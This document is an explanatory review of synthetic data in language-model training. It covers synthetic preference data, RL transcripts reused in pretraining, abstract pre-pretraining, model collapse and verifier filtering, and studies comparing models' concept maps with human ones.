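Models can also replace human judgments of preference. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one human comparison of two answers at about $1.30, and of a synthetic one at one to two cents. For a synthetic comparison, one model writes the conversation and both answers, and another chooses the better answer. With equal budgets of up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data for general helpfulness, but its benefit levelled off after a few hundred dollars. At $13,000, human data overtook the best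 synthetic result for two of three base models, though never for summarisation. Since a model judged the results, the comparison may favour answers that models tend to rate highly. Still, the hundredfold difference in price explains why so little recent post-training data comes from people.

### RL transcripts in a later model's pretraining

An RL run produces millions of scored attempts. A developer can keep the successful ones and train a later model to predict them token by token, as if they were web pages. *It's All Training* reports that laboratories already add reasoning traces to their pretraining mixes, including traces from DeepSeek's R1. One purpose is to overcome the "cold start", in which a new model can't yet reason well enough to earn rewards. Olmo 3's mid-training and Microsoft AI's fine-tuning use traces similarly, but later in training.

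RL rollouts could supply a large amount of training text. The hypothetical V4-Pro run at FLOP parity would generate about 25 trillion rollout tokens. If DeepSeek kept a fifth of them, it would have 5 trillion tokens, equal to 15% of the text it used to pretrain V4-Pro. A model trained on that text would have a lower human-text share by tokens, even if the developer never ran RL on that model. The compute for training on the rollouts would count as pretraining, so the model's RL share of FLOPs wouldn't reflect the change.

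To test what reasoning traces add, PleIAs retrained its 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH without them, keeping everything else as equal as possible. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly changed (42.2% with traces, 41.8% without), but accuracy on open-ended tests fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. The losses were mainly in truthfulness and specialised reasoning, while recall of facts stayed the same. This is only indirect evidence about RL transcripts, because SYNTH's answering model wasn't trying to earn a reward when it wrote the traces. It also had the source passage in view and wrote in a terse notation of arrows and symbols that PleIAs designed.

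Real transcripts also have faults. A developer controls the initial question but little of what follows, and a correct final answer can come after mistaken steps. A transcript can also contain habits that RL happened to reward or failed to discourage, such as Microsoft AI's mixed-language reasoning. A later model pretrained on these transcripts would learn to predict those habits along with human prose.

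The amount of this material in the training data of current frontier models is unknown. Developers seldom report RL transcripts separately from other synthetic text, and web crawls may also include unlabelled transcripts that users have posted online.

### Brackets and cellular automata

The data furthest from human writing contains no words. Researchers use it for pre-pretraining, a short phase before ordinary pretraining that is supposed to teach general skills such as keeping track of structure. In one version, a program generates random sequences using up to 128 types of bracket. The only rule is that every opening bracket must eventually be closed, so pairs may cross, as in `( [ ) ]`.

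Another version uses cellular automata. A program fills a grid with random symbols, then repeatedly updates every cell according to its neighbours, using a small neural network with random parameters as the update rule. It discards runs that are too simple, as measured by file compression, and cuts the remaining grids into small patches that serve as tokens.

The banana paragraph can't enter either process, because neither takes a document as input. People influence the output only by choosing the rules and the filter.

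Early experiments reported that this helped models learn language, but two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether the benefit is real. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) first reproduced a published result. A phase of training on cellular-automaton data reduced a 400-million-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.4%. They then changed the scale of the random numbers used as the model's initial token representations. That change alone improved the model trained without automaton data by 9.0%, and adding the automaton data no longer helped.

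When Stern and colleagues held total compute fixed, abstract data never beat human text on prediction loss. Even with only 100 million human tokens available, repeating them was a better use of compute than training on abstract data. Abstract data helped when models used extra compute to train on it in addition to 50 or 100 million human tokens, but this gain had disappeared by 1 billion human tokens. The models also began to forget the abstract patterns as soon as they started training on language. Mixing the same data in throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't clearly improve their performance on language.

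In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) found a lasting benefit in larger models. They pretrained models on four data mixtures, first training some of them on brackets for 500 steps. In nine of twelve combinations of mixture and model size, bracket training raised the average benchmark score by at least 0.6 points. In a longer run with 3 billion parameters, the bracket-trained model scored higher after 63 billion tokens than the ordinary model did after 84 billion. The gain was smaller at 7 billion parameters.

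Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested the original explanation, that brackets prepare a model for the nested structure of grammar. Only one of the twelve combinations showed a stable improvement in judging whether sentences are grammatical, but all twelve got better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text. Cellular automata, which have no nested grammar, helped about as much as brackets. A task that only required removing duplicates lowered scores by 7.2 points. They conclude that the useful skill is finding a particular item far back in a sequence.

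The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Stern and colleagues relied mainly on prediction loss, while Yamaguchi and colleagues reported benchmark scores and claimed no improvement in loss. The difference in measures can't fully explain the disagreement, because Stern and colleagues' largest run, with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, showed no benchmark gain either. Yamaguchi and colleagues used one initialization scheme and ran most configurations only once. Repeating their 3-billion-parameter experiment with several initializations would be the most informative next step.

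If retrieval is what transfers, it might help a model connect "she" in the banana paragraph with "my grandmother" in the sentence before, but it would not teach the model what a grandmother is. The abstract phase also does not seem able to replace human text. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed web text from the later pretraining and left only code and mathematics, the average gain fell from 1.9 points to 0.2.

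### What is known about named models

Microsoft's Phi series was an early test of synthetic pretraining. Microsoft trained Phi-1.5, released in 2023, mostly on synthetic textbooks, but brought back selected web pages for later Phi models. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft's argument for using synthetic text in Phi-4 was that it especially helps reasoning when ordinary web text brings diminishing returns. Microsoft also acknowledged a risk of weaker factual grounding and more invented facts.

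By 2025, pretraining on synthetic text was common. Niklaus and colleagues list Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen3, a model from Nvidia and Arcee's Trinity Large among the models pretrained with hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Nvidia rephrased 2 trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), the reports on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 describe synthetic data for code, science, database queries, search and tool use, though some of that data was used in later stages of training.

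| Model | Synthetic text in pretraining | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (2023) | most of the corpus | *It's All Training* |
| Phi-4 (2024) | hundreds of billions of tokens | Niklaus and colleagues |
| Qwen3 (2025) | hundreds of billions of tokens | Niklaus and colleagues |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | some rephrasing, amount not stated | *It's All Training* |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 (2025 and 2026) | some rephrasing, amount not stated | *It's All Training* |
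| Nemotron 3 (2025) | some rephrasing, amount not stated | *It's All Training* |
| Trinity Large (2026) | hundreds of billions of tokens | Niklaus and colleagues |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | none intended | Microsoft AI |
| PleIAs's SYNTH models (2026) | the whole corpus | *It's All Training* |

The two extremes from 2026, MAI-Thinking-1 and the SYNTH models, show that developers can still choose how much synthetic text to train on. However, the largest model from PleIAs, which developed the SYNTH models, has only 13 billion parameters.

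For most models between these extremes, the descriptions above show that developers used synthetic text, but not what share of the training text it made up. A count of "hundreds of billions" is too imprecise to calculate a share from, and developers may train a model on some text several times and other text only once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published synthetic shares for their current flagship models.

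Even a published percentage of human text would need a definition of what counts as human. In Niklaus and colleagues' standard mixture, half the tokens are original web pages and half are rewrites of such pages. Its human-text share is therefore 50% when counted by tokens, though nearly all of its subject matter came from people. People wrote none of the questions or answers in SYNTH's main corpus, but almost every question about the world goes back to an article that people wrote and selected. A developer could accurately describe either corpus as mostly synthetic or as grounded in human text.

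## When training on model output degrades a model

Developers usually base their synthetic text on human documents and mix it with human text. Research on model collapse mostly starts from a closed loop instead, where each model trains only on the previous model's output. Models in such a loop lose accuracy and variety over the generations.

### Refitting a bell curve

Draw $n$ numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and estimate its mean and variance from them. Then draw $n$ new numbers from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat. The standard estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. It tends to come out slightly low, because any set of numbers lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. The expected variance therefore shrinks a little each time:

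$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2_{t+1} \mid \sigma^2_t\big] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\,\sigma^2_t$$

With $n = 100$, each generation loses 1% on average. After 100 generations, $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original variance remains.

Most runs fall below this average, because the random errors multiply from one generation to the next and a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up. The median run keeps only about 13% of the original variance. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the downward bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that with a fixed sample size the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. The average stays constant because of a few increasingly rare runs with increasingly extreme variance.

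Larger samples slow the decay. Ott shows that the variance can avoid shrinking to zero only if the sample grows faster than in proportion to the number of generations. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles each generation, the standard estimate loses only about 2% of the variance on average, however long the loop runs. With a fixed sample size, the curve narrows to a spike. The mean drifts as it narrows, but the spike usually ends up well inside the range of the original numbers.

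### Why rare cases disappear first

The bell curve has only one kind of error, which comes from finite samples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists two more. A model may be too limited to represent the data, like a single bell curve fitted to the heights of adults and toddlers together. Training may also fail to find the best version of the model, even with unlimited data. All three errors pass into the next generation's training data and can build up there.

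A finite sample is most likely to miss rare cases. If a case has probability $p$, a sample of $n$ documents misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose the remark that a banana tree is a herb appears in one document in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 documents then has a 37% chance of missing it. For a remark 100 times as common, the chance is practically zero. A model that only counted its training examples would give the missing remark a probability of zero, and no later generation could recover it. Neural networks seldom assign exactly zero, so they forget more gradually, but each generation has less evidence of rare cases to learn from. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that in the counting model the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

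The way developers sample text can speed up the loss. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $T = 0.8$, this makes common outcomes more common. If people choose one of two phrasings 10% of the time, its share falls to 6% after one generation, 3% after two and about 0.1% after five. This happens even if every model learns its training data perfectly.

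In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured which constructions in real language lose diversity first when models are repeatedly trained on model output. They compare this process to the way a human language changes as each generation learns it from the last. In each of ten generations, they had LLaMA-2-7B or Mistral-7B write 50,000 passages, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least likely tokens. With LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%.

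The first constructions to disappear were those that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and sentences that stress one part of the message ("It was Mary who called"). They lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for constructions that depend only on grammar. Irregular verb forms became 43% less common. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but "went", which is far more common, mostly survived all ten generations. The pattern closely matched published data on how people regularise language.

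### The founding experiment and its speed

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reported the experiment that made model collapse widely known. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage of 64 tokens, the model wrote the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations. In their best-known example, the last model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

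The models got only slightly worse when a random 10% of the original data was mixed in at every generation. These models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the human text may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggested early on that a modest amount of human data can prevent most of the damage.

OPT-125m is tiny by current standards, and the sampling method worsened the degradation. The researchers generated text by beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. This removes unusual text before any learning error occurs.

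The speed of collapse in later experiments may be partly due to a software setting. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) studied loops that generate text with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. A user can give vLLM a seed, a number that fixes its random choices so that a run can be repeated. If every prompt in a batch has the same seed, vLLM uses the same random draws for all of them. A word favoured by the draw at the 20th token then appears there in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on these texts makes the word more likely, and if the next generation reuses the seed, the same draw favours it again.

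Liu and Han ran this loop for three generations with StableLM-2-1.6B. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that occurred only once. That share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when all prompts and generations used one seed, but stayed above 0.99 when every prompt had its own. Using separate seeds prevented the rapid loss of variety in all seven models that had shown it. Liu and Han also found signs of the problem in published data from another collapse study, where three-quarters of the texts in one generation each occurred 54 to 60 times.

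Even with correct seeding, five of the eight models drifted slowly and three became incoherent. By the third generation, 93% of the Granite model's texts contained long runs of symbols. A reused seed probably doesn't explain the *Nature* result, since beam search normally makes no random draws. But anyone assessing a report of collapse within three or four generations now needs to check how the researchers sampled.

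### Keeping the old data

In all these loops, each generation's text replaces the last, whereas on the web old pages mostly stay online as new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing data with accumulating it. They proved that accumulation keeps the error bounded in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements, and saw the same pattern in small language models trained on simple stories.

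In the regression loop, the first model learns from $T$ real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each later round adds $T$ new examples, with answers supplied by the latest model plus fresh noise. If each round discards the old examples, the noise from every round adds the same amount of error. After $i$ rounds the expected error is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = i \cdot \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

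which grows without limit. If the developer keeps everything, round $k$ supplies only one part in $k$ of the data, so its noise shifts the model much less. Ott extended the proof to inputs that vary between rounds and derived the exact expected error:

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \sigma^2 d \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{k(kT-d-1)} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

The factor $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64, is the sum of $1/k^2$ over all positive whole numbers $k$. The error never exceeds the first model's error multiplied by this factor, however many rounds follow.

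With 10 measurements and 100 examples per round, the first model's error is $0.11\sigma^2$. After 100 rounds of replacement, the error is $11.2\sigma^2$. With accumulation it is $0.18\sigma^2$, even though only 1% of the data is still real. In this setting, a falling share of human data does little damage as long as the original human data is kept. However, accumulation requires training the last model on 100 times as many examples as the first.

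### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They also studied regression, but mixed real and synthetic data in fixed proportions. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, writing that collapse can persist unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero.

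A regression with one measurement shows why. Suppose the true slope is $w$, but the generator has learned $w + \delta$. A model trained on unlimited data with a synthetic share $p$ learns the average, $w + p\delta$. If the measurement has a variance of one, the extra error is

$$p^2\delta^2$$

Adding more data of the same mixture can't remove this error floor, but the floor can be very low. It is a ten-thousandth of the generator's own squared error when 1% of the data is synthetic, and a quarter when 50% is.

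The two results differ partly in what they assume about the generator. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each new generator adds only random noise to what it has learned, and this noise matters less as data accumulates. Dohmatob and colleagues consider a generator whose errors are consistently in the same direction, so they don't average out.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also define collapse differently from Dohmatob and colleagues. The former say a model collapses if its error keeps growing, while the latter say it collapses if adding data no longer brings it closer to the performance that real data would give. By the second definition, even the accumulating loop does badly, although its synthetic examples did little harm. After 100 rounds its error was $0.18\sigma^2$, whereas a model trained on 100 batches of real data would have an error of $0.001\sigma^2$.

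Such disagreements are common in this literature. Guo and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions of model collapse. Ott's analysis of the bell curve leads to opposite conclusions under two of them. The variance falls to zero, which counts as collapse under one definition. But the distance between the fitted curve and the original settles at a finite value, which does not count as collapse under a definition that requires the error to grow without limit.

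Strong model collapse is also compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that mixing in about 30% rephrased text made training more efficient. When data is limited, extra synthetic examples can reduce random error by more than the bias they add. The floor matters only once the model has enough data to approach it, and neither theorem shows how close a frontier model is to that point.

### How much human data is enough

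Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, tried to calculate the ratio of human to synthetic data that keeps a loop stable. In their model, every generation adds $\mu$ new human examples for each synthetic one and keeps all the old data. If $\theta$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to each possible output, $\theta_0$ the human probabilities and $\tau$ the effect of the sampling temperature, then in the long run

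$$\dot\theta = \tau(\theta) - \theta + \mu(\theta_0 - \theta) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for training error. Sampling pulls the model toward its own favourite outputs, and the human data pulls it back.

An earlier analysis measured the distance between two sets of probabilities as the straight-line distance between two points, which works badly when there are many possible outputs. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over half of a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and another spreads it evenly over the other half. The two models share no outputs, yet the straight-line distance between them is only 0.006. Marchi and colleagues instead use the Fisher-Rao distance, which is always at its maximum when two models share no outputs. By this stricter measure, the amount of human data required in the earlier analysis was too small.

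Their theorem gives a ratio of human to synthetic data that is sufficient for stability and depends on the probability of the rarest output. If that probability is one in a hundred, the temperature is 1 and training is perfect, the ratio is more than 20,000 human examples per synthetic one. But under the same conditions the equation reduces to $\dot\theta = \mu(\theta_0 - \theta)$, and any positive amount of human data eventually restores the human probabilities. The theorem therefore guarantees stability with a very large safety margin, so developers can't use its ratio as a practical minimum.

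If people choose a phrasing 10% of the time and the model again samples at a temperature of 0.8, the equation predicts that the phrasing will disappear when training includes no human data. Its share settles at about 1.3% with one new human example for every ten synthetic ones, and at about 6.8% with equal numbers. A training loop can therefore be stable and still have lost most of its rare cases. The "milder damage" in an experiment that keeps 10% human data may consist of losing rare cases while average performance stays good.

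### Selecting data with a verifier

Developers can also check synthetic text and keep only what passes. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe the effect with a simple formula. If a model answers a task $x$ with a program $c$ with probability $p(c \mid x)$, and a verifier accepts that program with probability $r(x,c)$, then the programs that reach the next model follow the distribution

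$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\, r(x,c)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the overall acceptance rate. Suppose 40% of the programs are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted programs are correct. A verifier doesn't have to be perfect to improve the data, but it does have to accept correct work more often than wrong work. If it accepts both equally often, the next model learns from the same mixture as before. Song and colleagues prove this for a model that reviews its own code and has come to give everything it writes the same score.

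A biased verifier can do harm even if everything it accepts is correct, and a developer who tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice. Suppose 10% of correct solutions take an unusual approach, and the verifier accepts those only half as often as the usual ones. The odds of the unusual approach halve with every generation, and after five generations it makes up about 0.3% of the data.

Song and colleagues tested several kinds of review on four code models. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. One filter checked that the code compiled. Another kept the quarter that the model itself scored as best. Every model got worse under every kind of review. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B shows how mixed the results were (scores are the share of problems solved on two programming tests):

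| Review | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| After five rounds, no review | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| After five rounds, code must compile | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| After five rounds, model scores its own code | 12.2% | 7.1% |

Song and colleagues conclude that stable self-training needs verification from outside the model. Their results support this only weakly, because self-scoring gave the best final HumanEval+ result for three of the four models and the outside checks were very lenient. The faulty line `items[start:end-1]`, which drops the last search result on each page, still compiles, and only a test of what the program does would catch it. The experiment shows that checks on form aren't enough, but not how the loop would perform with good unit tests.

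Guo and colleagues filtered passages by meaning, using a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, to score each one on whether a reader could answer questions about it, whether it contradicted itself and how well a summary preserved its content. They kept the best 70%. Their main measure was how consistently sentences with similar meanings took similar forms. Without a filter, this consistency rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of passages made almost no difference, with a final value of 0.33. With the meaning filter, the final value was 0.48, higher than at the start.

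Even with this filter, irregular verbs declined steadily, by 15% compared with 43% without it. This is probably because a passage with "wringed" is as easy to understand as one with "wrung". A verifier preserves what it tests for, but rare features that don't affect the score can still be lost.

Luo and colleagues show that a model can improve by training in a loop on its own output when a stronger outside model helps. They first found that ordinary self-generated training data made Llama-3-8B-Instruct better at some kinds of maths problem it already handled well, such as those about money, and worse in some weak areas, such as algebra. They then had models write new questions about their own weak points, and a stronger outside model checked the answers. Qwen-3-4B-Instruct's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% after training on human data. The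 gain is small, and the outside model matters because it adds knowledge that the loop lacks. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) likewise showed in *Beyond Model Collapse* that using a verifier to select training data can prevent collapse.

### What DeepSeek filters out

At least one leading developer has acted on this risk. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek removed "batched auto-generated and templated content" from its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. It also enlarged the multilingual part of the corpus to capture rarer knowledge from different cultures. Both steps protect the rare cases that repeated training on model output would erase first.

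The description of the filter includes neither the amount of text removed nor a comparison with a model trained on unfiltered text, so the filter's benefit is unknown. DeepSeek does train on model output in on-policy distillation, but it chooses the prompts and teachers for that stage. It has no such control over machine-made web pages, which come from unknown models with unknown sampling settings and often no checks. Mass-produced pages also repeat the same few patterns, which makes them poor training data whether a person or a model wrote them.

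Frontier developers can also keep their old human corpora, collect new human text, rewrite human documents and test code by running it. Each of these adds information that a closed loop lacks. The experiments therefore show what could go wrong if developers stopped doing these things, but they don't predict what will happen to models trained with all of them.

### Losing a concept and gaining a different one

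Collapse theory most clearly predicts that rare human-like concepts will fade. A model trained repeatedly on its own output might keep the everyday category "tree" but lose the knowledge that a grandmother might correct its use. Common categories could also narrow toward their most typical members.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found some evidence of such narrowing. They repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on its own professional biographies. When each biography began with a few words from a real one, a measure of social bias doubled in five rounds, from 0.51 to 1.02, and the gap between men and women in how well the model recognised their occupations grew from 13.2 to 19.4. With a different prompting method, that gap rose at first but ended at 13.5, almost where it began. In the first version, the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge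 also fell from 42% to 32%, so the bias grew as part of a wider deterioration. This training seems to have strengthened very human associations, such as "nurses are women", at the expense of the exceptions.

Collapse theory is much less informative about whether a model gains concepts that people don't have. Xie and Hu describe the simplest loop for language, in which the model eventually produces the same output forever. Each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its probability at the start. Sampling error alone can remove human cases or change how common they are, but it can't create new ones.

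The other kinds of error can take a model outside human text. Granite's strings of symbols are an example, but they look like breakdown rather than a new way to sort the world. In theory, a chain of learners also drifts toward the assumptions that each learner brings to the data. The learners in Guo and colleagues' experiment were fresh copies of models already trained on a vast amount of human text, so their assumptions were largely human too. "Wringed", for example, is a new form that follows an ordinary English rule, and a child might well say it. A chain of models that started from random parameters could drift somewhere less familiar, but the experiment didn't test that.

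A model develops a new category only if something in its training favours that category, such as a reward for predicting timber yields, and the standard theory of model collapse includes nothing of this kind. The remedies for collapse wouldn't necessarily prevent new categories from forming. A developer could keep every human document, verify every synthetic one and still reward a model for grouping plants in a way no person would.

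Measures of variety wouldn't reveal such a change, and they can even miss a breakdown. Almost all of Granite's four-word sequences were still unique as its text turned into nonsense.

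## How human text shapes a model's concepts

If models learned their human-like categories from human text, then training on it makes their concepts more human-like, and this effect may weaken as human text makes up a smaller share of training data. But models might have learned the same categories from any sufficiently rich data about the world.

### Why predicting people should teach their categories

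The text a model trains on already reflects how its writers categorize the world. They use "banana tree" and "palm tree" in similar sentences because people plant, sit under and cut down both. As the linguist John Rupert Firth put it, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). A model that treats such words alike can apply what it learned about one to the other, which lowers its prediction error.

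Predicting a particular writer also requires tracking the distinction a speaker is making. In the banana paragraph, the grandmother says that the plants "weren't trees at all, just very big", and the next word is "herbs". A model that has learned only the everyday category might give "herbs" a probability of 5%, for a penalty of 3.0. A model that has also learned the botanical category, and detects that she is correcting a common mistake, might give it 60%, for a penalty of 0.5. Training favours the lower penalty, so it rewards the model for tracking her distinction.

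Learning to predict human text rewards a model for learning human categories, but the model need not use them for anything else. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* raises the possibility that a very capable model might understand the world through unfamiliar categories and keep a separate, human-like set just for predicting people. An auditor could then find human concepts in the model and wrongly assume that they guide everything it does.

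Some of what a model has to predict has little to do with human concepts, such as the computer logs in its training text. Its vocabulary also has four separate tokens for "tree", depending on whether the word has a capital letter and whether a space precedes it, while a forest tree and a family tree can share one token.

Ordinary prediction also penalises a model for not guessing a writer's exact wording. After "this sticker can be", a writer might choose "placed", "put" or "attached". If writers choose these 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, a model that knows those odds perfectly still has an average penalty of 1.09. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, tried an objective that counts any word from a set of synonyms $T^*$ as correct:

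$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = -\log \sum_{t \in T^*} p(t \mid S)$$

where $S$ is the text so far. In the sticker example this penalty is zero, because the three words together have a probability of 100%.

In one experiment, nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on about 2 million tokens of web text, using synonyms that each model had generated. The models' similarity scores for pairs of sentences then matched human ratings better than after ordinary training on the same text. Random sets of "synonyms" didn't produce the same gain, and neither did extra copies of the text with synonyms swapped in. The human text was the same in each case, so the training objective, as well as the amount of human writing, affects how human-like a model's concepts are. Since the synonyms came from the models, much of the necessary knowledge was already in them.

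### From triplets to a similarity score

Researchers can test whether a model's concepts resemble people's by asking both the same questions about similarity, such as whether a chipmunk is more like a bear or a butterfly. Most people would probably choose the bear, since chipmunks and bears are both furry mammals, but someone thinking about size might choose the butterfly.

Each answer puts a constraint on a map of the concepts. Choosing the bear means that

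$$d(\text{chipmunk}, \text{bear}) < d(\text{chipmunk}, \text{butterfly})$$

where $d$ is the distance between two points on the map. An algorithm moves the points around until the map agrees with as many answers as possible. With enough triplets, the answers determine the layout quite precisely, even though nobody ever estimated a distance.

The next step is to compare the model's map with the human one. Procrustes analysis shifts, rotates and rescales one map to fit the other as closely as it can. The score is

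$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error that remains}}{\text{squared spread of the human map}}$$

Suppose the human map is a line with the chipmunk at −2, the bear at −1 and the butterfly at 3. The model's map has the chipmunk at −2 and both other animals at 1. No shift or rescaling improves the fit, so the errors are 0, 2 and 2, and their squares sum to 8. The squares of the human positions sum to 14, so the score is $1 - 8/14$, or 0.43.

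An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect match, but even unrelated maps score above 0 because the procedure picks the rotation that fits best. For two unrelated maps of 128 points spread evenly over 30 dimensions, the expected score is about 0.17. It is lower if the points vary mainly along a few dimensions.

### What predicts a human-like map in 77 models

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Each model made 35,000 judgements about 128 everyday objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. The human map came from an earlier study in which 12,340 people chose the odd one out of three objects, 4.7 million times in total.

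Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a human-like map. In a regression that included all the measured properties, its coefficient was 0.13, more than twice that of any measure of model size. Size alone correlated with higher scores (0.45), but parameter count had no significant effect once the regression included the other properties, though models with wider layers still scored somewhat higher. Layer width and some of the other properties largely determine parameter count, so the regression can't cleanly separate their effects. Instruction tuning was also a strong predictor in a repeat of the test with 213 emotion words.

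It is less clear that instruction tuning changes a model's concepts. The maps came from the models' answers, not their activations, and a model that has learned to answer questions will give less erratic answers. The scores did rise with performance on an instruction-following test (a correlation of 0.68). FastText, an older and much smaller system that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, also scored notably high. It doesn't answer questions, so bad answers can't lower its score. Its result suggests that information about which words appear near each other is enough to produce much of the human map, and that some untuned models may represent similarity better than their answers show.

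Studdiford and colleagues also tested versions of four models saved after successive stages of training:

| Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | RL with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
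| Average | 0.269 | 0.333 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the average by 0.064, although Llama's score fell. Preference tuning raised all four scores, by 0.039 on average. RL with verifiable rewards had no consistent effect. Llama gained 0.072, OLMo 13B barely changed, and OLMo 7B lost 0.116, or about two-thirds of its gain from the two previous stages.

The average change from RL was −0.012, but with only three models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to +0.23. That range is too wide to tell whether RL generally makes concepts more or less human-like. RL was also probably a very small part of these models' training, so the results are weak evidence about a model trained with half its compute on RL.

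Reducing the share of training tokens that come from human text doesn't necessarily make a model's similarity judgements less human-like, at least when the added text imitates helpful answers to people's questions. Much of the text in supervised fine-tuning now comes from other models, yet this stage still tended to raise the score.

### Prediction and reward in an invented language

Finished models differ in many ways besides their training objective, so comparing them can't isolate the objective's effect. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models with the same design but different objectives, and compared them with the brains of people learning the same language.

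The language, Brocanto2, describes moves in a board game. It has 13 words, including four nouns and four verbs, and its sentences put the verb after the object. Over seven days, 102 adults listened to phrases and sentences, judged whether each was grammatical, and were told after each answer whether they were right. The researchers scanned the participants' brains on the first day.

Each model had two layers and about 15 million parameters. One was trained to predict the next token in grammatical sentences. Two others were trained to judge sentences, one from labels that gave the correct answer and the other by RL from rewards for its own answers. Because there were only two possible answers, a reward identified the correct answer just as a label did. The feedback therefore gave both models the same amount of information, but training used it differently.

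To compare a model with a brain, Yang and colleagues measured how much the model's responses to the two sentences in every pair differed, did the same for the brain, and checked whether the two sets of differences matched. They counted only the part of each model's match that the other models, an untrained model and sentence length couldn't explain.

The prediction model best matched the patterns that learners shared, even though they were learning from feedback rather than practising prediction. It matched better than the other models in 8 of 12 brain networks. Its brain maps were also very similar across ten training runs from different random starting points, with an average correlation of about 0.86, compared with about 0.12 for the label-trained model. The reward-trained model averaged 96% accuracy on its task over ten runs but showed no significant match with brain activity, so a model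 can learn to give correct answers without organising sentences as people's brains do.

Brain activity related to the label-trained model helped predict how well each person would judge new sentences on day seven. Predictions based on early behaviour alone had a correlation of 0.27 with the actual results, and adding this brain activity raised it to 0.43. Brain activity related to the prediction model, which best matched what learners have in common, didn't significantly improve the forecast.

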